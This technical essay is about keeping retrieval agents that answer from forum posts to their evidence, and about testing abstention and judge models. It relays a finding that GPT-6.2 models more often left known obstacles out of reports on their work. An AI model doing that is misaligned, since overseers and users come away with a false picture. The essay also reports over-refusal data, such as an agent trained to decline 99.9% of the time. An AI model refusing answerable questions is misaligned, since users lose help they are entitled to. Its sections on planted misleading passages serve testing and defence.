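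GRADE also separates the size of an effect from the certainty about it, and gives reviewers fixed wording for each level of certainty. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, recommend a plain statement when certainty is high, "probably" when it is moderate, "may" when it is low, and a statement that the evidence is very uncertain when it is very low. An agent's builder could likewise fix which words go with which evidence, so that the agent never writes "passengers say" based on one post.

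The GRADE ratings themselves don't suit community evidence well. Forum posts have no control group and come from people who chose to post, so almost every community answer would be rated very low. A label that hardly ever changes has the same weakness as the standard disclaimer. GRADE was also developed for questions about how well a treatment works, but people often ask communities whether something has ever happened to anyone. One believable account may be enough to answer that question.

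Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, can publish a review even if no study meets its criteria. In *Empty Reviews*, Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues (2012) counted 376 of these in August 2010, or 8.7% of Cochrane's active reviews. Such a review sets out the question, the search and the criteria, and typically lists the studies that came close and the reasons for excluding them. The ferry agent can report its own near misses in a sentence: "I found two posts about ordinary bicycles and one about another company, but neither answers your question."

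An empty Cochrane review is stronger evidence of absence than an agent's empty search. The reviewers fix their criteria in advance, search several databases and normally have two people screen the results. Medical researchers also have journals and trial registers in which to record their work, so if the reviewers find no trials of a treatment, there is a fair chance that nobody has run one. Passengers have no duty to report their crossings, so dozens may have taken an e-bike aboard even if the agent finds no posts about it.

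## Making a model keep to its evidence, and testing that it does

Even when a builder has decided exactly what the traveller should read, the model may still write something else. The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt, which works surprisingly well when the model is simply filling gaps in the evidence. It helps much less against misleading posts and leaves some exaggeration, so the builder also has to measure how the agent behaves with the instruction in place.

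### A pilot on partly covered questions

Most tests of whether a model declines to answer give each question a single score. But the traveller asked about several things at once, and the posts cover only some of them. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a pilot study from November 2026, Vahid Mohammadi scored each part of a question separately. He wrote five scenarios about UK immigration, studying abroad and software tools, each with a three-part question. In one, a visa applicant asks whether they must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered.

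Each question came with six versions of the reference text. Three versions covered one part of the question, two covered two parts, and one covered all three. That made 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. The incomplete texts were meant to lead the model to a conclusion they didn't support. For example, one stated that the applicant pays the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the payment buys. That text doesn't support the conclusion "Healthcare is free for all of you", although it seems to.

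A second model then read the text, the question and the answer, and gave one of six verdicts on each part.

| Verdict | Does the text cover this part? | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Answered from the text alone |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | Answered, but added something unsupported |
| Needless withholding | Yes | Gave no answer |
| Correct withholding | No | Made no claim |
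| Unsupported claim | No | Made a claim anyway |
| Refusal | Either | Declined on safety or policy grounds |

Under the rules, a claim counted even if it was hedged, as in "I don't know, but it usually depends on your visa." An added claim counted even if it was true, and so did a claim made stronger than the evidence supported. Advice counted only if it stated a fact.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times under each of two prompts. One prompt presented the text as reference material. The other also told the models to "Answer only from the reference material above" and to say so wherever the material didn't cover part of the question.

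| | Claude Haiku 4.5, no instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5, instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts needlessly withheld | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| All parts handled correctly | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |

The figures of 71% and 90% therefore describe what these models do without instructions on how to use the text, not what they are capable of. Llama's caution also led it to withhold 7% of the parts it could have answered, while Claude Haiku withheld none of those it could have answered.

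The measured rate of zero is uncertain because the five answers to each case partly repeat one another. If we count only the 40 uncovered parts, finding no unsupported claims is still compatible with a true rate of about 7%. When Mohammadi had a stronger model judge the same answers, the measured rate was 2%.

In most of the errors that remained despite the instruction, the model strengthened a claim, often by reducing a qualified statement to a yes or no. The text stated that many job sites prohibit bots, and the model answered with a flat "No". "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". A community agent will constantly be at risk of this error, because people like the traveller ask yes-or-no questions and the available posts are anecdotes. A builder could also instruct the model to keep each post's qualifiers and give the number and dates of the accounts, but nobody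 has tested that wording.

Two of the pilot's rules don't suit a community agent. The first counted silence as correct withholding, so an answer that skipped the traveller's question about charging would pass, even though she might take the omission to mean that charging is no problem. The second counted a labelled fallback as an unsupported claim, so an explanation of why ferry companies worry about lithium batteries would fail however clearly the agent marked it as general knowledge. A builder who wants agents to report gaps needs a separate verdict for silence, and one who allows fallbacks needs a separate verdict for labelled fallbacks.

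The study is small. One person wrote all the cases, and the two models are neither large nor new. More important here, the models worked from short reference texts that were assumed to be correct. Forum posts can be old, sarcastic or planted, and telling a model to stick to them doesn't help when they are wrong.

### When the evidence itself misleads

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested that case on three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from two collections with answers in Wikipedia, and the models saw each question with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" version, all five passages ranked highly in a search but lacked the answer. In the "misleading" version, four passages lacked the answer, and the fifth had originally contained it, but software had replaced the right name with a wrong one of the same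 kind. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn became one about Anne Archer and still read smoothly.

When instructed to decline if the passages held too little information, the models answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence. But they still answered an average of 41.6% of the questions with misleading evidence, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and the collection. Of those answers, 63% gave the planted name. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the average share of questions answered only to 37.8%.

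The result for missing evidence is much better than the one Chen and colleagues reported, in which 12 models given a similar instruction still answered at least 40% of the questions they should have declined. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues' cases came closer to containing the answer. Another is that Setiawan made every model fill in a field marked "answer" or "abstain", and two of the three models almost never answered with missing evidence even when the prompt gave no guidance on declining. Nobody has tested the field's effect separately, but it takes little effort to make an agent record such a decision for each part of a question before it writes.

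The 41.6% is harder to interpret. Nothing in the five passages contradicted the planted name, so a careful person with no other knowledge would probably have believed it too. The scoring also counts any answer as a failure, even a correct one. An agent that wrote "one commenter says the company allows e-bikes" would fail this test, even though the traveller would know that the claim rested on a single comment. The study is a good argument for attributing claims and counting independent accounts, because an instruction to decline applies only when the posts contain no answer, and a planted comment provides one.

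Setiawan also tried checking the answer against the model's own knowledge. The model answers once with the passages and once without. If it is confident in the answer it gave without them and the two answers differ, the system declines to answer. In a variant, a separate model compares each passage with the answer given from memory, and the system declines if any passage contradicts that answer.

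| Approach | Misleading evidence: questions answered | Good evidence: questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance on declining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to decline | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare with the model's own answer | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Compare the passages with the model's own answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Both checks rejected many sound answers. They would also be nearly useless for the ferry, because the model has no reliable memory of one company's boarding practice to compare with the posts. In one pairing of model and collection, the model declined 95% of questions when it had no passages, so the comparison was rarely possible and the rate of misled answers fell only from 13.6% to 13.0%. Setiawan presents the checks as diagnostic tools and suggests looking for agreement between passages or running a second, independent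 search instead. Frontier models might do better, but the study didn't include any.

### Stopping before the model writes

An instruction leaves the model writing the answer to decide whether it has enough evidence. Ordinary software can instead stop the process before that model runs. *EidosDoc* (Lin, Luo and Tang, 2026) builds both options into a system that answers questions about documents with tables and charts. A small model scores how well each retrieved piece of text answers the question, from 0 to 1. If the top three scores average less than 0.4, the system can either return "Not enough information" at once or pass the text to a large language model with an added instruction to give that reply if the evidence falls short.

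Stopping early gave correct refusals in 98% of the cases where the evidence was insufficient, compared with 94% when GPT-4o made the decision. Lin and colleagues don't report the number of cases or how often either option refused questions it could have answered. Without the rate of wrong refusals, the comparison means little, because a system that refused every question would score 100%.

The *EidosDoc* scores have an advantage over plain similarity because GPT-4o labelled the training examples by whether a text was relevant and sufficient. The small model therefore learned something closer to whether a text answers the question than whether it is on the same subject. But averaging the scores would be a mistake for community evidence. One excellent first-hand account scoring 1 and two irrelevant posts scoring 0 average 0.33, so the system stops, while three half-relevant posts average 0.5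 and it continues. An agent that searches forums should look at the best score as well as the average, since a single good account may be the only evidence available.

Stopping early also withholds the whole answer, even when the evidence supports part of it. Stopping the ferry answer altogether would be wrong, because the posts support a report of one crossing. A sensible alternative is to split the question into parts, let software write the line about any part for which the search returned nothing, and let the model write about the rest. The software can take its line straight from the search log, so the model cannot embellish it.

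### Obstacles that agents leave out

The agent may also know about a limit and not mention it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a finding from the company's safety report that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work.

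These were reports on agents' work, so the finding applies to forum searches only by analogy, but the analogy is close. If the search of the cycling forum timed out and the agent answered from the travel forum alone, "I found no posts about charging" would be true but would mislead the traveller about how thoroughly the agent had searched. The finding also shows that a newer model can be worse in this respect than its predecessor, so a builder should rerun the tests after every upgrade. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists a test named "Broken Search Tool", and a community agent needs a similar test.

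A builder can have the software report search failures directly, without relying on the model, because the software already detects when a request times out.

### Training a model to decline

Builders who run their own model can also change its weights. If training rewards only right answers, guessing is the best policy. The obvious fix is to reward declining as well, but it is hard to decide how large that reward should be.

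Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, first tried fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a set amount for declining. When they trained an agent from scratch with a reward of just 0.05 for declining, it declined 99.9% of the time. Declining is easy to learn and is always rewarded, whereas an agent that can't yet search well gets little reward for trying to answer.

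Adding unanswerable questions to the training without rewarding the agent for declining to answer gave inconsistent results. When such questions made up 30% of the training questions, an agent trained from scratch declined to answer 52.2% of the test questions, while one that had already learned to search declined 1.8%.

Their own method, AWA-RL, sets a different payment for each question:

1. A larger model produces 5,000 examples of searching and reasoning, and the agent, built on Qwen2.5 7B, learns to imitate them.
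2. A version of the agent trained without any payment for declining attempts each training question. This gives an estimate $p$ of the chance that it gets that question right.
3. The agent practises on 5,000 questions with a Wikipedia search tool and makes several attempts at each. Right and wrong answers still earn 1 and 0, but declining earns more on questions with a low $p$.
4. Within each batch, software compares how often the agent declined with how often the estimates imply it should have. Too much declining lowers the payment, and too little raises it.
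5. The training then makes attempts that scored above the average for their question more likely.

Before the adjustment in step 4, the payment for declining is

$$r = 1 - \max(p,\ 0.05)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1 that the researchers call "courage". Take a question that the agent gets right 30% of the time. With $\gamma = 1$, declining earns 0.70, far more than the 0.30 it can expect from answering. With $\gamma = 0.2$, declining earns only 0.21, so it should try. The point at which declining starts to pay is a 50% chance of being right in the first case and roughly 25% in the second.

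The table gives results for agents that had completed step 1, averaged over three sets of questions that require combining several facts. The last two columns, calculated here from those averages, give the score per 100 questions when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 or 4 points.

| Training | Right | Declined | Right, of those answered | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 |
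|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for declining | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% | 11.6 | −119.2 |
| Fixed payment of 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% | 27.6 | −30.3 |
| Fixed payment of 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% | 29.3 | −10.6 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% | 25.0 | −58.7 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 1$ | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% | 29.9 | −17.8 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend $\gamma = 0.2$, which raised the share of given answers that were right from 55.9% to 66.2% and lowered overall accuracy by only 2.3 points, an attractive tradeoff. Their preferred measure gives equal weight to that share and to overall accuracy, with no explicit penalty for a wrong answer. Adding a penalty changes the ranking. At a penalty of 4, the fixed reward of 0.8 that they reject as too blunt loses the least, and an agent that declined every question would score zero, which is better than every row. AWA-RL's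 more convincing advantage is that training from scratch no longer collapsed.

The method has further limits for community agents. The tests used questions with known answers, so they show whether an agent declines when it would have been wrong, not whether it notices that nobody has posted on the subject. A right answer earns full marks even if the agent remembered it instead of finding it, although a judge model also scored the citations. The researchers warn that an agent trained this way may decline more often on subjects where models already do badly, such as minority cultures. People with rare conditions or questions about small places could also get fewer answers.

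Other teams have worked on the training examples. *GRACE* (2026) warns that if cases with and without sufficient evidence differ in some obvious way, the model learns that superficial difference. It therefore edits the retrieved passages to make half the cases insufficient, while keeping the number of passages the same and the unedited ones in their original order. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to follow a refusal with something useful, either a question to the user or the name of the missing piece of information. That is close to what a coverage statement needs, and the training doesn't take much computing. A hundred steps of reinforcement learning on a model with 3 billion parameters took about 20 hours of computing on data-centre graphics processors.

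Most builders should still start with the instruction. It takes a minute to add, it cut one model's rate in the pilot from 71% to zero, and it works with models whose weights only their developer can change.

### Building a test from the community's own posts

Public benchmarks can help a builder narrow the choice of model. On RefusalBench, which Setiawan cites, models given several documents with a question made the right decision about whether to refuse in fewer than half of cases. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark grades evidence on five levels, including partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer, and models tested on it answer too readily when sources conflict. Neither benchmark shows how an agent will treat four replies in a cycling forum, so a builder has to test that with the community's own posts.

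The most informative test is to ask the model the same question several times, with different posts to draw on each time, so that any change in the answer comes from the evidence. The ferry question might have these versions.

| Version | Change to the posts | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Reports one crossing, three years ago |
| Gap | Remove the passenger's post and the comment repeating it | States that the search found no account of an e-bike on this ferry |
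| Near misses | Remove both, then add two more posts about ordinary bicycles | The same |
| Copies | Add three reposts of the passenger's story | Still counts one account |
| Planted claim | Add a comment claiming that the ship has free charging points | Attributes it to one commenter, or leaves it out |
| Failed search | Make one forum's search return an error | States which forum it could not search |

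After the supporting posts are removed, the same information may remain in a quotation, a reply or a moderator's summary, so somebody has to search the rest of the collection for it by hand. Even then, the model may already know the answer, as in the test of LogicalRAG, where about one answer in ten was right without the supporting passages. Running each question with no posts shows how many correct answers to expect from the model's prior knowledge.

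If the builder only deletes posts, the agent gets a short set that obviously lacks an answer, and it could pass the test because it has learned, or just happens, to treat short sets as unanswerable. Replacing each deleted post with a near miss, a post on a neighbouring subject, keeps the number of posts constant and comes closer to what a live search would return.

A builder needs two kinds of test. The first gives the model a fixed set of posts and shows how well it reads them. The second runs the whole agent, with its own searches over the edited collection, and also shows whether extra rounds of searching lead it to answer when it would otherwise have declined. A failure in the second test could come from the search or the model, and the first test helps to tell which.

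Each version should run several times, and on more than one day. In early runs for the pilot, Mohammadi found that a model's output was repeatable within a day but not between days. One case got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs, and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later. This happened even with the model's temperature set to zero, which is supposed to make output repeatable by having the model always pick its most likely next word.

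Repeating a question measures how consistently the agent answers it, but doesn't replace testing new questions. If a revised prompt cuts unsupported answers from 12% to 8% of uncovered questions, a test needs roughly 900 different uncovered questions for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It needs somewhat fewer if both prompts get the same questions. A test with 40 questions can detect only large effects, such as the drop from 90% to 6%.

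### Checking the judge

Thousands of answers are too many to check by hand, so a language model usually scores them, and its mistakes affect the result. In the audit of Reddit Answers, one verifier rejected more than twice as many claims as the other. The pilot gives more detail on why this happens.

Mohammadi labelled three samples of 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts. He and the judge agreed on 28 parts in the first sample, but the rules had no verdict for a covered answer with an added claim. After he introduced that verdict, agreement fell to 18 of 30. After he clarified the rules, agreement was 20 of 30 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge and 22 of 30 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

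Raw agreement flatters a judge, because two people who picked verdicts at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For 20 of 30, with chance agreement of about 0.31, it comes to $(0.67 - 0.31)/(1 - 0.31) \approx 0.52$. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The three rounds gave 0.89, 0.45 and 0.52, and the stronger judge 0.61.

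The human grader reread his ten disagreements with the judge, Claude Haiku, from the last round. He decided that the judge had missed three answers that were stronger than their sources, that he himself had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases, that the judge had the better reading of two, and that two could go either way. People and models can both easily see whether an answer is there, but they struggle to see whether it is slightly stronger than its source. That error is the most likely to remain once a prompt forbids gap-filling.

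Changing the judge changed the findings.

| Answers by | Handled correctly: Haiku as judge | Handled correctly: Sonnet as judge | Claims added to covered parts: Haiku as judge | Claims added to covered parts: Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no instruction | 54% | 30% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | 44% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instruction | 99% | 90% | 2% | 17% |
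| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction | 87% | 81% | 8% | 19% |

Without the instruction, Claude Haiku led Llama by 10 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 19) when Haiku was the judge, but the lead disappeared when Claude Sonnet was the judge. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, since Sonnet found the most additional faults in them, but Haiku was also more lenient than Sonnet with Llama's answers. Haiku and Llama write differently, so these figures can't show whether Haiku favoured its own answers or was just a more lenient judge. With the instruction, Haiku stayed ahead of Llama and gap-filling fell by a very large amount under both judges. Both judges are Anthropic models, and a judge from another company would have been a better check.

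Off-the-shelf measures can be worse than a purpose-built judge. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, has a "faithfulness" score that measures the share of an answer's statements supported by the supplied text. On 20 hand-labelled answers, the pilot's judge agreed with Mohammadi in 19 cases about whether the answer contained any unsupported claim, and RAGAS agreed in 15. RAGAS marked down every answer, including the five in which he found no unsupported claims, because it counts advice and statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Tuning an agent to raise this score would therefore train it to drop its coverage statements.

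A hand check can also correct the judge's totals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound parts. If the true rate is $x$, the judge reports $0.80x + 0.05(1-x)$, so

$$x = \frac{\text{reported rate} - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05}.$$

With this judge, an agent with a true rate of 8% gets a reported rate of 11%, and one with a true rate of 60% gets 50%, so the judge understates how much worse the second agent is. The correction can only be as accurate as the hand labels it uses, and 30 labels are too few. A few hundred, with a second person labelling some of the same answers, would make it more reliable. The builder should repeat the labelling and correction whenever the rules or the judge change.

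### Two agents compared

After the answers are judged, someone has to decide which agent is better. For example, two hypothetical agents might each be tested on 100 questions that the posts cover and 100 that they don't.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Covered: right | 90 | 80 |
| Covered: wrong | 5 | 3 |
| Covered: declined | 5 | 17 |
| Uncovered: invented an answer | 60 | 8 |
| Uncovered: declined | 40 | 92 |

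A benchmark that counts only right answers puts A ahead, 90 to 80. If scoring instead follows the rule for deciding when to answer, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining, and −4 for a wrong or invented answer, A scores $90 - 4 \times 65 = -170$ and B scores $80 - 4 \times 11 = 36$.

This assumes that every invented answer is wrong. If half of them happened to be right, as might happen with yes-or-no questions, and received full credit, B would still lead A by 56 to −20.

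The test also has as many uncovered questions as covered ones, and real traffic may not. If $g$ is the share of questions with a gap and $c$ the penalty, the scores per 100 questions are

$$A = (1-g)(90 - 5c) - 60gc, \qquad B = (1-g)(80 - 3c) - 8gc.$$

| Share of questions with a gap | Penalty 1: A | Penalty 1: B | Penalty 4: A | Penalty 4: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.8 | 72.8 | 54.5 | 63.0 |
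| 50% | 12.5 | 34.5 | −85.0 | 18.0 |

With gaps in only 5% of questions, the choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A is better if a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good, and B is better once the harm is a little more than twice as great. B is better when gaps exceed about 1% of questions at a penalty of 4, or about 13% at a penalty of 1.

A site about popular phones may have few gaps in its posts and forgiving users, so A would serve it well. An agent that answers questions about single ferry routes will have many more gaps. A builder can estimate the share of questions that the posts don't answer by checking a few hundred real ones from the agent's logs by hand.
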